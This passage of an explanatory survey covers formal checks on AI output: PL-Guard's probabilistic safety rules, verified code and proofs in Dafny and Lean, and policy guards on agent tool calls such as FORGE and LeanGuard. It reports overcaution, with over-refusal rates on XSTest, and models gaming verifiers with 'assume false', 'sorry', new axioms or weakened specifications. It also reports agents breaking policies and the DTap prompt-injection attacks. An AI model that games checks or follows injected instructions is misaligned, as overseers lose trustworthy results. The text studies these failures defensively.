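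P(over_refusal) = 0.867 × 0.621 ≈ 0.54.

PL-Guard acts when a rule's probability exceeds 0.5. It first checks the rules about harmful answers and recommends refusing or rewriting if any of them exceeds that threshold. Otherwise, it checks the rules about needless refusals and recommends a helpful answer if any of those exceeds it. If no rule exceeds the threshold, it recommends keeping the original answer. The balloon question therefore gets a helpful answer.

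The independence assumption matters in this case because, without it, the probability that both facts are true could lie anywhere from 0.488 to 0.621, a range that includes the threshold. The facts may well be related, since both probabilities come from one model reading one conversation. Multiplying the probabilities also makes rules with several uncertain facts hard to trigger. If a request is probably harmful (0.7) and the answer probably gives instructions (0.7), the combined score is 0.49 and PL-Guard doesn't intervene.

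The opposite problem arises when several rules lead to the same conclusion. The policy in the main test has eight rules that define a harmful answer. If the rules were independent and each had a 0.1 probability of applying, the probability that at least one applied would be 1 − 0.9⁸, or 0.57, even though no single rule had much support. PL-Guard avoids this by comparing only the highest rule probability with the threshold.

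### Harmful answers and needless refusals

Chatterji and colleagues tested PL-Guard on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts, many of which sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones. Over-refusal is the share of safe prompts that the system refuses or needlessly limits, and unsafe compliance is the share of unsafe prompts that get harmful guidance. All four methods used Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 model, and a different model, Qwen3.5-35B, graded the results.

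| Method | Unsafe compliance | Over-refusal | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 22.0% | 2.0% | 12.3 |
| Policy in the prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% | 14.8 |
| Language-model judge | 6.0% | 5.2% | 33.4 |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% | 30.4 |

Compared with the judge, PL-Guard prevented 11 more harmful answers and refused 23 more safe prompts. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the harmful answers are and how often real users send prompts like these. Ordinary prompts seldom sound as alarming as XSTest's safe ones, so over-refusal would probably be lower in normal use. Putting the policy in the prompt stopped every harmful answer in half the time, but it made the model refuse a third of the safe prompts.

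It's hard to say how much of the result is due to the rules that combine the answers, because PL-Guard also differs from the judge in asking about facts one at a time and in using token probabilities instead of a written verdict. A judge with an adjustable threshold might reach a similar balance. The number of facts had only a modest effect. A policy with 4 facts gave 2.0% unsafe compliance and 16.4% over-refusal, one with 16 facts gave the results in the table, and one with 24 did no better. The drop from 2.0% to 0.5% amounts to three prompts.

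The rules do make errors easier to trace. In one failure, a user asked how to get another person's official record, and the model explained which government office to approach. PL-Guard put the probability that the request was harmful at 0.060 and the probability that the answer gave harmful instructions at 0.107. Their product is about 0.006, so it kept the answer. ProbLog had combined the numbers correctly, but the policy had no fact about records that belong to someone else. Chatterji and colleagues suggest adding one, along with a fact about whether the user has authorization. (They also think that sending someone to the proper office is arguably safe, whatever the benchmark's label.)

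Better facts would help only if their probabilities were calibrated, so that, for example, 80% of the facts with a probability of 0.8 turned out to be true. Nobody has calibrated PL-Guard's scores in this way. PL-Guard also cannot enforce the action it recommends, because the original language model writes the final answer. The model receives the rule probabilities and the recommended action, but it may follow the recommendation only in part.

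## Generating proofs and programs that a machine can check

Most errors in checking prose come from translating it into logic. A generator can avoid this translation by writing its output in a formal language and attaching a proof that the output meets a specification, a formal statement of what the output must do. A checker then accepts the output only if the proof is valid. When the output is a program, computer scientists call this approach proof-carrying code. The proof can cover what the program computes, whereas type-constrained decoding aims only to produce programs that compile.

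### Trusting the checker instead of the generator

In Lean, the checker is the kernel, a small program that tests whether every step of a proof follows from earlier steps by the rules of logic. The test is the same whether a mathematician, a language model or a program that tries steps at random wrote the proof. If the kernel is sound, any statement it accepts follows from the axioms, which are the assumptions that Lean takes without proof.

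The search for a proof can therefore be as reckless as its designers like. Suppose a model finds a valid proof of some true statement in 1% of its attempts. The chance that at least one of 300 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95,

and the failures cost only computing time, since the kernel rejects them. Retrying is riskier with a fallible checker such as AWS's, which may eventually approve a faulty answer. With a sound kernel and consistent axioms, a false statement never passes, however many attempts the model makes.

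A Lean user still has to trust the kernel, the axioms and the statement being proved. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, both pass logical conditions to an SMT solver. Their users also have to trust the solver and the code that generates the conditions, which is far more code than Lean's kernel contains. In return, the solver fills in many steps that a Lean proof has to spell out.

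### A verified search for the lowest fare

This Dafny method returns the lowest price in a list of fares:

```
method LowestFare(fares: array<int>) returns (low: int)
  requires fares.Length > 0
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < fares.Length && fares[k] == low
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < fares.Length ==> low <= fares[k]
{
  low := fares[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < fares.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= fares.Length
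    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && fares[k] == low
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> low <= fares[k]
  {
    if fares[i] < low { low := fares[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` and `ensures` lines are the specification. The `requires` line is a precondition, which lets the method assume that the list isn't empty. The two `ensures` lines are postconditions, which require that the result is one of the fares and that no fare is lower than the result.

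The loop goes through the list and keeps the lowest fare so far in `low`. A loop invariant is a condition that holds before the loop starts and after every pass. Together, the three invariants mean that `low` is the lowest of the first `i` fares. With fares of 120, 90 and 150, `i` is 2 and `low` is 90 after one pass.

Dafny can't run the loop on every possible list, so it proves five things that together cover them all:

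1. The invariants hold at the start, when `i` is 1 and `low` is the first fare.
2. Each pass preserves them. If the next fare is below `low`, it becomes the new `low`, and it is also below every earlier fare. If not, `low` was already no higher than the next fare.
3. The invariants imply the postconditions at the end. The loop stops when `i` reaches the length of the list, and by then "the first `i` fares" means all of them.
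4. The loop does stop, because each pass leaves one fare fewer to examine.
5. The program never reads past the end of the list.

The programmer or the model usually has to supply the invariants for Dafny. Without the last invariant, Dafny would reject this program even though the code is correct, because nothing would connect the loop to the second postcondition. Such a verifier is sound but can reject correct programs, and much of a generator's work goes into proof hints that have no effect when the program runs.

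### A specification that a useless program meets

Without the second postcondition, the specification only requires the result to be one of the fares. Dafny then accepts a method whose entire body is `low := fares[0];`, which returns the first fare however expensive it is. The proof is valid, but the specification no longer expresses what the customer wanted.

*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral et al., 2026) describes a similar case in a published benchmark. The method should compute how many rungs someone must add to a ladder so that no step exceeds a given distance. The specification, which the benchmark had labelled "strong", has only one postcondition, that the answer isn't negative, so Dafny accepts a program that always returns 0. For a ladder whose single rung is at height 463, with steps of at most 1, the right answer is 462.

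Silva and colleagues call a specification strong if it permits exactly one output for every input that meets the precondition, and weak if it permits more than one for some such input. The full fare specification is strong. If outputs *a* and *b* both satisfy it for the same input, then *a* ≤ *b*, because *b* is one of the fares and no fare is below *a*. By the same reasoning *b* ≤ *a*, so the two are equal.

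Their tool first attempts a proof of this kind in Dafny. If that fails, it makes small changes to the program, keeps the altered versions that still verify, and runs them on sample inputs. If one of them gives a different output from the original program, the specification is weak. Anyone can check this evidence in Dafny without trusting the tool.

Of 3,910 verified methods from two benchmarks, 3,323 had weak specifications. Most of these were already labelled weak, but 16.3% of all the labels were wrong. People assigned the 218 labels in the smaller benchmark and got 20 wrong, nearly all by labelling weak specifications as strong.

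Strength in this sense is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good specification. A request for any free window seat has several right answers, so a correct specification of it is weak. A specification that requires the lowest fare to equal 0 is strong because it permits only one output, but that output is wrong for most lists of fares.

Experts write weak specifications too. IronFleet, a distributed system verified in Dafny, was designed to carry out each request exactly once, but its specification didn't require this. Silva and colleagues report that when other researchers disabled the code that removes duplicate requests, the system still passed verification.

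In the extreme case, a verified program has no postcondition at all. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced a published method in which a model solves Python problems by first writing Dafny. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs on the HumanEval set, but only 5.3% of the accepted programs had any postcondition, and 1.9% had one that referred to a definition in a separate specification. For the programs without a postcondition, Dafny had proved little more than that they terminate and perform no illegal operations. The model was following its instructions, since the example in the prompt had no postcondition either.

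Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that rejects a program component unless at least one of its postconditions refers to a separate specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the system's verified programs still failed hidden tests. Wrong or weak specifications are the most likely cause, though faults in the tests or in the conversion to Rust could explain some failures.

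### Success rates in Dafny, Verus and Lean

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues introduced the term "vericoding" in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) for generating a program and its proof from a formal specification. They collected 12,504 specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. They tested nine models on over 2,000 tasks in each language, usually giving each model five tries per task and the verifier's error messages between tries.

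The tasks differed between languages, so the scores don't show which language is hardest. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addressed this with equivalent specifications of 77 textbook algorithms in all three languages. After verification, a language model also judged whether each program implemented the requested algorithm and checked it for cheating. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

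| Tasks and models | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vericoding tasks, best single model | 67.5 | 30.9 | 17.9 |
| Vericoding tasks, at least one of nine models | 82.2 | 44.2 | 26.8 |
| Textbook algorithms, Gemini 3 Flash, verified | 55.8 | 26.0 | 9.1 |
| The same, after the judge | 40.3 | 24.7 | 7.8 |
| Textbook algorithms, GPT-5.3 Codex, verified | 49.4 | 14.3 | 23.4 |
| The same, after the judge | 42.9 | 11.7 | 11.7 |

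Dafny is easier than Verus and Lean even when the tasks are the same. Its numbers behave as in mathematics, whereas Verus programs use Rust's fixed-size numbers and must be proved not to overflow. Whether Verus or Lean is harder depends on the model. Some of the programs that the judge removed do satisfy the specification, which covers only results and so allows a simpler algorithm. One example is union-find, a method of tracking which items belong together, written without the shortcut that makes it fast.

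Models have improved since, and more rounds of feedback help them a great deal. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) translated 250 competition problems into Dafny. GPT-5.5 solved 11.6% of them in a single attempt. A system that returned the verifier's messages to the model for up to 20 rounds solved 56.4%, ranging from 75% of the easy problems to 28% of the hard ones.

By October 2026, coding agents without special tools could solve between 93 and 100 of the 100 tasks in one Lean test, according to *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026). Whether a proof counts as a solution depends partly on which axioms the test allows. Under a stricter axiom policy, Claude Opus 5's score at low effort fell from 99 to 87.

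### Screening out empty proofs

A model that has to produce output that passes the checker may avoid the proof altogether. In Dafny, it can write `assume false`, which makes the verifier accept a contradiction from which any claim follows. In Lean, it can leave the placeholder `sorry` in place of a proof or declare the goal itself as a new axiom. It can also replace the specification with a trivial one.

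Mechanical checks catch most of these. Bursuc and colleagues blocked known bypasses and kept the model from editing the specification. Breen and colleagues required every original precondition and postcondition to remain in the file, searched for constructs that skip the proof, and used a language model to look for subtler tricks, such as redefining a term so that it is always true. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) uses Lean to list the axioms each proof depends on and rejects any axiom that the benchmark didn't supply.

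How a test scores partial success also matters. *Vero* (2026), which tests whether agents can build whole verified code repositories, counts a repository as solved only if the agent proves every specification. A missing proof may mean only that the agent ran out of time, but it may also mean that the code violates the specification.

These checks don't fix a specification that was weak from the start. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand, they judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% poorly translated. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) describes a stronger safeguard in VeriContest, a benchmark for Verus. Experts reviewed its specifications, and its main problems come with deliberately altered test cases that a correct specification must reject. A test case with 0 as the wrong answer would have exposed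 the flaw in the ladder specification.

### Fermat's Last Theorem and the enormous theorem

Mathematics suits this arrangement well because people can often agree on a short formal statement even when the proof is very long. Fermat's Last Theorem states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is a whole number above 2. When Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, reviewers took two months to find a critical gap, and he needed a year to fix it.

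In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, with a researcher occasionally telling them which results to tackle first. Anthropic reports that they proved 30,300 theorems and used 29,500 of them in the final proof. Lean checked the proof, and a separate program confirmed that its statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and contains no placeholders for missing steps. Someone who doubts the result can therefore check one short statement and those axioms instead of reading the proof's 13 million lines.

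The agents failed at first because they lost track of the project's state. They succeeded after moving to a platform that kept a graph of the statements still to be proved and the links between them. About 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, came from the failed attempts. An agent can build on a theorem that another agent proved without judging that agent's reliability, because the kernel has already checked the proof.

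Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a second run with 1,000 agents, no researcher directing them and no special platform. One agent led, and the other 999 took assignments. They finished in 28.7 hours with a third of the tokens used in the first run, but they started with 59 intermediate milestones, the necessary definitions and 47 theorems that the first run had proved. The result shows how much faster a proof can be completed once someone has worked out the plan. It doesn't show that agents can prove the theorem from scratch in a day.

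The proof of the classification of finite simple groups is much longer. Finite groups describe symmetries, such as the 24 rotations of a cube, and the simple ones are their building blocks. Roughly 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) reports that Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents, which produced a complete Lean version in 24 days.

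| Project | Agents | Time | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem, first proof | Dozens | 11 days | 13 million |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, second run | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | About 1.9 million |
| Classification of finite simple groups | Dozens | 24 days | 43.1 million |

The work on the classification also exposed problems in the published proof. Most were minor, such as typographical errors or missing conditions, but Axiom counts 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record that the team had to resolve. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. The published argument had been accepted by human readers but could not be verified by the kernel, so Cureton, Ilin and colleagues had to take a different route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

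Checking the statement takes more work here than for Fermat's theorem, because the classification lists several infinite families and 26 exceptional groups, and Lean needs a definition of each. If one of those definitions is wrong, the proof could be valid but prove a slightly different theorem. A sceptical mathematician would therefore have to read the definitions, though not the 43.1 million lines.

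Both projects formalized proofs that people had already found. Anthropic contrasts this with AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced new mathematics. Anthropic also says that Claude has written many of its recent new results in Lean alongside the ordinary proof, apparently using the partial formal proofs to test its ideas.

### The work of proving, and programs that run too slowly

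Formal proofs are long because they must include even the obvious steps. The classification took about 2,900 lines of Lean per printed page. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, which covers a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry, took about 2,100 per page. The first Fermat proof used about six billion output tokens, partly because the agents had to formalize much background mathematics first.

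For programs, the proof has been much harder to generate than the code. On *VeriContest* (May 2026), the strongest model wrote correct code from a description for 97.5% of problems but a correct proof for only 13.8%. It produced a matching specification, program and proof for 6.8%. A later paper by a different team addresses this gap with a Rust verifier that can use Lean for the proofs.

*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs total 180 million lines, or nearly 1.5 million per library (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). They cover only security properties, so a verified library could still compute a wrong result.

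A verified program can also be too slow to use. Breen and colleagues converted their verified solutions to Python and ran them under the original competition's limits:

| Difficulty | Verified | Passed the tests | Too slow | Too much memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75 | 32 | 39 | 4 |
| Medium | 52 | 6 | 44 | 2 |

None of the 127 programs returned a wrong answer, but 89 exceeded a limit. The specifications had no speed requirement, so the system could choose slow programs that were easy to prove correct, and converting them from Dafny to Python slowed them further. Fast solutions would have met the same specifications, so in terms of the refund example, the loss comes from poor search rather than from the rule.

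One remedy is to use the slow program as the specification for a faster one. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), an agent rewrites a Lean function and proves that the new version returns the same result for every input. Agents improved 156 of 189 benchmark programs this way. They also made 92 proved rewrites in 17 software projects converted to Lean, all of which ran faster when the researchers timed the functions individually. A programmer can therefore start with the version that is easiest to prove correct and optimize it later.

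### Deciding what to prove

As proofs become easier to produce, specifications take up more of the remaining work. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) made this argument in *The proof is in the spec* after an Anthropic engineer reported that Claude had formalized a software package in Lean and fixed 16 sets of bugs. The bugs were real, but such a proof applies to the Lean model of the software, so it doesn't cover anything the actual code does that the model omits. Proofs about compiled code, such as those for the 123 libraries, avoid this gap.

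Even careful authors make mistakes in specifications. Breen and colleagues had to revise 14 of their 250 specifications after a language model compared them with the original problems. Zhao and colleagues cite a finding that 10% of Verina, another benchmark, had errors, even though its creators had validated it with tests. Zhao's team had experts write and review every specification in their own benchmark by hand. That is practical for 77 algorithms, but would be expensive for a company whose software changes every day.

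Many tasks have no formal specification. A developer can formally specify that a booking system never sells the same seat twice, but not that its error messages are helpful or its page is easy to use. GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype built with Microsoft Research, therefore combines proofs with tests. The team first reviews and approves what the software should do. A coding agent then writes the program and a proof for Verus to check, and tests cover the parts that cannot be proved.

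## Checking an agent's tool calls before they run

Even if an airline has proved that its booking software never sells a seat twice, an agent using that software can still cancel the wrong booking. A tool call is already structured as a tool's name and arguments, such as `cancel_reservation(reservation_id = "K4T")`, so a guard can test it against formal rules without first translating prose into logic.

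### From a proposed call to a verdict

The guard is an ordinary program between the agent and its tools. For a cancellation, it works as follows:

1. The model proposes the call.
2. The guard intercepts it and looks up the relevant facts in the airline's database, such as who owns the booking and whether any of its flights has departed.
3. The guard evaluates the rules on those facts.
4. If the rules allow the call, the guard passes it to the tool. If not, the database stays as it was, and the model receives a refusal, often with a reason, and can propose something else.

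In τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, only the prompt forbids an agent to cancel a booking once the customer has flown any part of it, so a call to the cancellation tool goes through anyway. FORGE, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, enforces the same rule outside the model. In simplified form, its rule is

```
deny(Call) :- tool(Call, cancel_reservation),
              booking(Call, B),
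              flown(B).
```

The guard denies a call if it goes to the cancellation tool and names a booking `B` that includes a flown flight.

A rule in the prompt is text that influences which token comes next. For the rule to work, the model has to apply it, look up the flight's status, read it correctly and keep refusing if the customer argues. The rule in the guard runs on every cancellation and takes the status from the database, so the model can't cancel the booking even if it wrongly concludes that the flight never left. The guard doesn't check what the model writes, so the model can still send the customer a message confirming the cancellation.

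Some facts exist only in the conversation, such as whether the customer agreed to a change. FORGE's airline rules accept a confirmation from anywhere in the conversation that led to the call and don't tie it to a particular reservation, so a "yes" to one change could authorize another. *LEANGUARD* ties each confirmation to the exact call and the current state of the database, and accepts it only once. But in its tests, a language model stood in for the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded consent incorrectly.

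### Which rules a guard can enforce

A guard needs precise rules, but most research on agent safety has not used them. In April 2026, Hong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published a review of 80 agent security and safety benchmarks. Forty-nine (61%) give the agent no rules and rely on its common sense. Another 19 (24%) state only goals with undefined terms, such as refusing anything "unsafe". Together, these 85% state no requirement that anyone could verify. Seven benchmarks state verifiable requirements, and the other five were unclear.

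Unstated expectations can also conflict. In a benchmark for sales software, the agent should refuse in one task to say whether a sales lead counts as qualified but answer a nearly identical question in another, so no single rule fits both tasks.

Benchmarks show what researchers test, so they may omit rules that exist in practice, such as an airline's written policies. The five benchmarks with rules for the agent as a whole all cover agents with narrow jobs, whose designers can list the possible actions in advance. Such a list is much harder to write for an agent that can browse the web and run any program.

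Hong and colleagues then sorted the rules of three benchmarks by whether a program could enforce them.

| Benchmark | Enforceable rules |
|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 42 of 51 (82%) |
| CAR-bench (voice assistant in a car) | 17 of 18 (94%) |
| MedAgentBench (medical records) | 34 of 57 (60%) |
| Total | 93 of 126 (74%) |

The medical benchmark had no such rules, so a language model wrote them for the study. Excluding those, 59 of the 69 remaining rules (86%) are enforceable. Coverage figures like these also weight every rule equally, whether it concerns a fog light or a drug dose.

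Hong and colleagues considered six kinds of check:

| Check | Airline example |
|---|---|
| API validation | Cancel a ticket only if it belongs to this customer |
| Schema constraint | Reject any output that is neither a valid tool call nor a message to the customer |
| User confirmation | Have a program, not the model, ask the customer to confirm |
| Response template | Show a fixed summary after a cancellation |
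| Temporal logic | Block all other tools until the customer's identity is confirmed |
| Information flow | Keep other passengers' data from reaching the agent |

The first four are simple to build, and they are enough for 88 of the 93 enforceable rules. API validation, which tests a call's arguments against stored data, covers most of them by itself. The other five, all medical, need temporal logic or information flow. But a few rules about the order of events can account for many errors. In LeanGuard's tests on τ²-bench, 411 of the 1,702 calls it stopped came too early or out of order, for instance before the agent had identified the customer.

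Four kinds of rule resisted enforcement:

- **Manner.** A medical assistant should stay neutral and avoid offering medical judgements.
- **Invention.** The agent should give no information that didn't come from the user or a tool.
- **Procedure.** When taking a booking, the agent should first collect the customer's details and then those of the trip.
- **Common sense.** The agent should not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it.

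Air Canada's chatbot broke a rule of the "invention" kind.

Designers can sometimes substitute a cruder rule. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can enforce this perfectly, but a customer who asks for "money back for the delay" would get none. FORGE stays closer to the original rule by deriving from the conversation whether the customer asked for compensation, so enforcement is only as reliable as that step.

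### Violations and task success

In the last part of their study, Hong and colleagues ran agents on the same three benchmarks with and without guards. The prompt contained the full policy in both conditions. In the runs without guards, the same checks recorded violations but didn't block them.

| Benchmark and model | Tasks with a violation, no guard | Tasks solved, no guard | Tasks solved, with guard |
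|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (airline), GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-bench (airline), GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With guards, the violation rate was zero in every case, because the guard rejects exactly the calls that the checks count as violations. The guards cover only the rules that someone encoded, which leaves out the 33 rules that could not be enforced and the ten medical rules that needed an expert.

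A stronger model reduces the need for a guard but doesn't remove it. Without guards, GPT-5 violated rules on the airline tasks less than half as often as GPT-4o, although another 10% of its runs couldn't be classified. When simulated users tried to make the unguarded GPT-5 medical agent break a rule, it did so in 62% of 50 tasks.

Success rose in all four comparisons, but the two airline results could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.18 and 1.00), since there were only 50 tasks. The size of the medical gain depends on the baseline. With the benchmark's original two generic tools for sending web requests, the agent solved 64% of the tasks. Hong and colleagues replaced these with eight narrower tools, which cut violations from 39% to 23% but lowered success to 59%. Adding the guard raised success by eight points to 67%, but five of those points only made up for the loss from the narrower tools,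 and 67% is not significantly better than the original 64%.

### Permits, requirements and forbids

Hong and colleagues built their checks into each tool separately. LeanGuard, published in November 2026, keeps the rules in a separate policy, written as a Lean program, and adds a proof that the program applies them correctly. The Lean-Agent Protocol for financial actions also writes its policy in Lean.

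A LeanGuard policy attaches three kinds of rule to tools. A permit marks a call as belonging to an allowed class, and without one LeanGuard denies the call. A requirement is a further condition that the call must meet. A forbid blocks a call even if it meets every other condition. LeanGuard admits a call if and only if

(at least one permit holds) and (every applicable requirement holds) and (no applicable forbid holds) and (no check ended in an error).

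For a cancellation, the permit covers the agent's use of the cancellation tool. The requirements include that the agent has identified the customer and read the booking, and that the customer owns the booking and has confirmed this exact cancellation.

The condition about errors matters when data is missing. If a booking has no departure time on record, a program that treats missing facts as false would allow the cancellation as if the flight hadn't departed. Datalog, the logic language FORGE uses, treats missing facts this way, so FORGE's rule above has no effect if the guard never receives the fact that the flight has flown. FORGE's airline policy reduces this risk by requiring the agent to retrieve the booking first. LeanGuard treats missing or malformed data as an error and denies the call.

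Three operators let the rules refer to earlier events:

- `PREVIOUS` requires that a condition held at the preceding relevant event.
- `ONCE` requires that a matching event happened at some earlier point, such as the agent reading the booking.
- `SINCE` requires that a condition has held without interruption since an earlier event. For example, the customer may have to have stayed logged in since confirming their identity.

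A rule can restrict each operator to a time window, or to events about one customer or booking so that reading one booking doesn't count as reading another. All three operators check only past events, because a guard has to allow or block a call before it can observe what follows. This limits what any such guard can enforce.

LeanGuard also records each admitted call before the tool runs. If a refund request times out and nobody knows whether the money was sent, a rule that allows only one refund still blocks a second attempt.

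The developers defined the meaning of policies in temporal logic, separately from the code that evaluates them. They proved that, for every policy and situation, LeanGuard admits a call only if the situation satisfies the policy under that definition. This rules out errors in how the evaluator combines the rules. Lean checks the proof when it builds the policy, so individual calls need no new proof.

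The guarantee holds for a deployed agent only if the facts that reach the guard match the real state of the system and every call with consequences passes through the guard. An agent that could open its own network connection might bypass it. FORGE makes the same two assumptions. The theorem also doesn't cover the formalization. For τ²-bench, a language model drafted the rules and people corrected them by hand, producing 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean that cover 43 tools.

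### What LeanGuard's denials cost

*LEANGUARD* tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench. Each model attempted every task three times: once without a guard, once with a guard that denied tool calls without giving a reason, and once with a guard that named the broken rule and included a hint when it denied a call. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

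| Tasks | No guard | Denial without a reason | Denial with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail (114) | 73.9 | 65.3 | 66.0 |
| Airline (50) | 68.8 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Telecom (114) | 73.3 | 73.0 | 75.8 |
| All (278) | 72.7 | 68.9 | 70.9 |

In 1,390 runs per condition, agents solved 53 fewer tasks when the guard denied calls without giving a reason than when there was no guard, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.007). When the guard gave reasons, agents solved 25 fewer tasks than with no guard, which may be due to chance (*p* = 0.21).

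In return, LeanGuard prevented every call its policy forbids. Without it, at least 28 of the 1,390 runs included a forbidden call that changed data. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers couldn't check afterwards whether customers had consented. A language-model judge, which also considered rules outside the Lean policy, reported violations in 9.7% of runs without a guard, 5.6% with denials that gave no reasons and 6.5% with denials that did. Some of the violations it reported under LeanGuard were mistaken. In 18 cases, for example, it flagged roaming on a phone line that the system had recorded as abroad.

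The checks add little delay. FORGE's monitor took a median of 0.19 milliseconds per decision with 32 agents running at once. Denials can add more delay than the checks, since the agent has to try again. In a system of agents that looked up drug information, FORGE required a supervisor's approval before each session. It denied agents that had no approval, and they then asked for it and retried, which raised the average run from 59 to 67 seconds. Their answers were correct in all 15 runs with or without FORGE.

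### Feedback and repair after a denial

An agent that doesn't know why a call failed often repeats it. When LeanGuard denied a call without giving a reason, the agent repeated the call and was refused again 30% of the time, compared with 22% when it received a reason. Reasons also raised the number of denied actions that agents later carried out properly, for example after obtaining the customer's approval, from 34 to 48, though that was still only 9.1% of denied actions. Agents solved about three quarters of the tasks in which they recovered this way, with or without reasons, so feedback seems to help by making recovery more common.

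The overall score rose from 68.9% to 70.9% when denials came with reasons, but the gain could be chance (*p* = 0.13). The largest model did worse with reasons, scoring 71.2% instead of 75.9%. But in most of the tasks it solved only with bare denials, the run with reasons had no denials, so the reasons can't have caused the difference in those tasks.

LeanGuard can also search for a correction itself. It tries up to 32 changes to the call's arguments, in order of preference, and returns the first resulting call that it can prove the policy allows. A separate condition defines which changes preserve the user's intent. If a customer has spent 60 of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend 70 more, LeanGuard might reduce the amount to 40, provided the task allows a smaller purchase.

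The researchers ran this search on the recorded denials. Of 1,613 denials under the policy, 252 were due to argument values, and LeanGuard proved a repair for 88 of these (35%), in a median of 2 milliseconds. Most of the repairs sent a refund to the original payment method. The other denials needed something an edit can't supply, such as an earlier step or the customer's approval, or concerned an action that the agent had already completed or could never take.

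No agent received any of these repairs, so their effect on task success is unknown. When an agent later made the repaired call on its own, it solved the task in 16 of 22 cases, compared with 7 of the other 66. This suggests that many repairs would have been useful, but agents that found the right call may also have been doing better in other ways. The proof shows that the policy allows the repaired call, but the customer may still want something else.

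### A guard that grants no write permissions

LeanGuard's second test used DTap, a benchmark in which attackers try to redirect agents with malicious instructions. The researchers let agents read a customer's own records and public data but not change anything. Attacks placed in the request itself succeeded in 5.9% of cases, down from 57.9%, and attacks placed in other text the agent read succeeded in 3.8%, down from 22.3%. The agents completed 12.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 53.1%.

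Missing permissions caused nearly all of this loss. With the guard, agents failed 1,918 ordinary cases that they solved without it. In 992 of these, LeanGuard refused to register a patient, and in another 810 it first blocked some other write that nobody had authorized. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely require changes, success stayed at 75%. The loss therefore comes from the rule itself, and enforcing it better could not recover the lost tasks.

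The same restriction makes the protection look better than it would in normal use, since an agent that can't change anything can't do most kinds of damage. The harm from the 289 attacks that still succeeded was in the text of the reply, which the guard doesn't check. None of them involved a call that changed data.

### Why task success rises in one study and falls in the other

Hong and colleagues found that guards raised task success, while *LEANGUARD* reports a fall. Much of this conflict disappears when the results are compared on the same tasks. Hong and colleagues used only the airline part of τ²-bench, and on that part LeanGuard with reasons also raised success, from 68.8% to 71.2%. FORGE raised it from 74.7% to 81.5%.

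LeanGuard's loss came from retail, where FORGE raised success from 86.3% to 87.4%. LeanGuard's retail policy lets an agent modify each order only once, which is stricter than the benchmark's own policy, and 158 of the calls it stopped broke this rule. This stricter formalization therefore probably caused part of the retail loss.

Blocking a call raises the score only if the agent was about to fail the task and can then find a permitted way to complete it. Results for FORGE are consistent with this. They cover 150 pairings of an airline task with a model, with four attempts at each. In the 33 pairings where FORGE blocked at least one call, the success rate rose from 38.6% to 69.7%. In the other 117, it was 84.8% with or without FORGE.

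In FORGE's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 76% of the airline runs with a denial still succeeded. LeanGuard's much smaller Qwen models did worse. They solved about 35% of the tasks in which they received a denial and didn't recover from it, and they rarely recovered. Small models thus seem to benefit less from denials, although the two policies and sets of tasks also differ.

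### What each rule language can express

A rule can use only the facts that its language can refer to. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) and *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduce two more languages for writing rules about agents. The table compares them with FORGE and LeanGuard.

| System | What a rule can refer to | What can happen after a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | The tool's name and arguments | The agent gets an error message, a person decides, or the run ends |
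| AgentSpec | Whatever a programmer's function can compute from the request and the run so far | The agent stops, a person decides, a preset action runs, or the model reconsiders |
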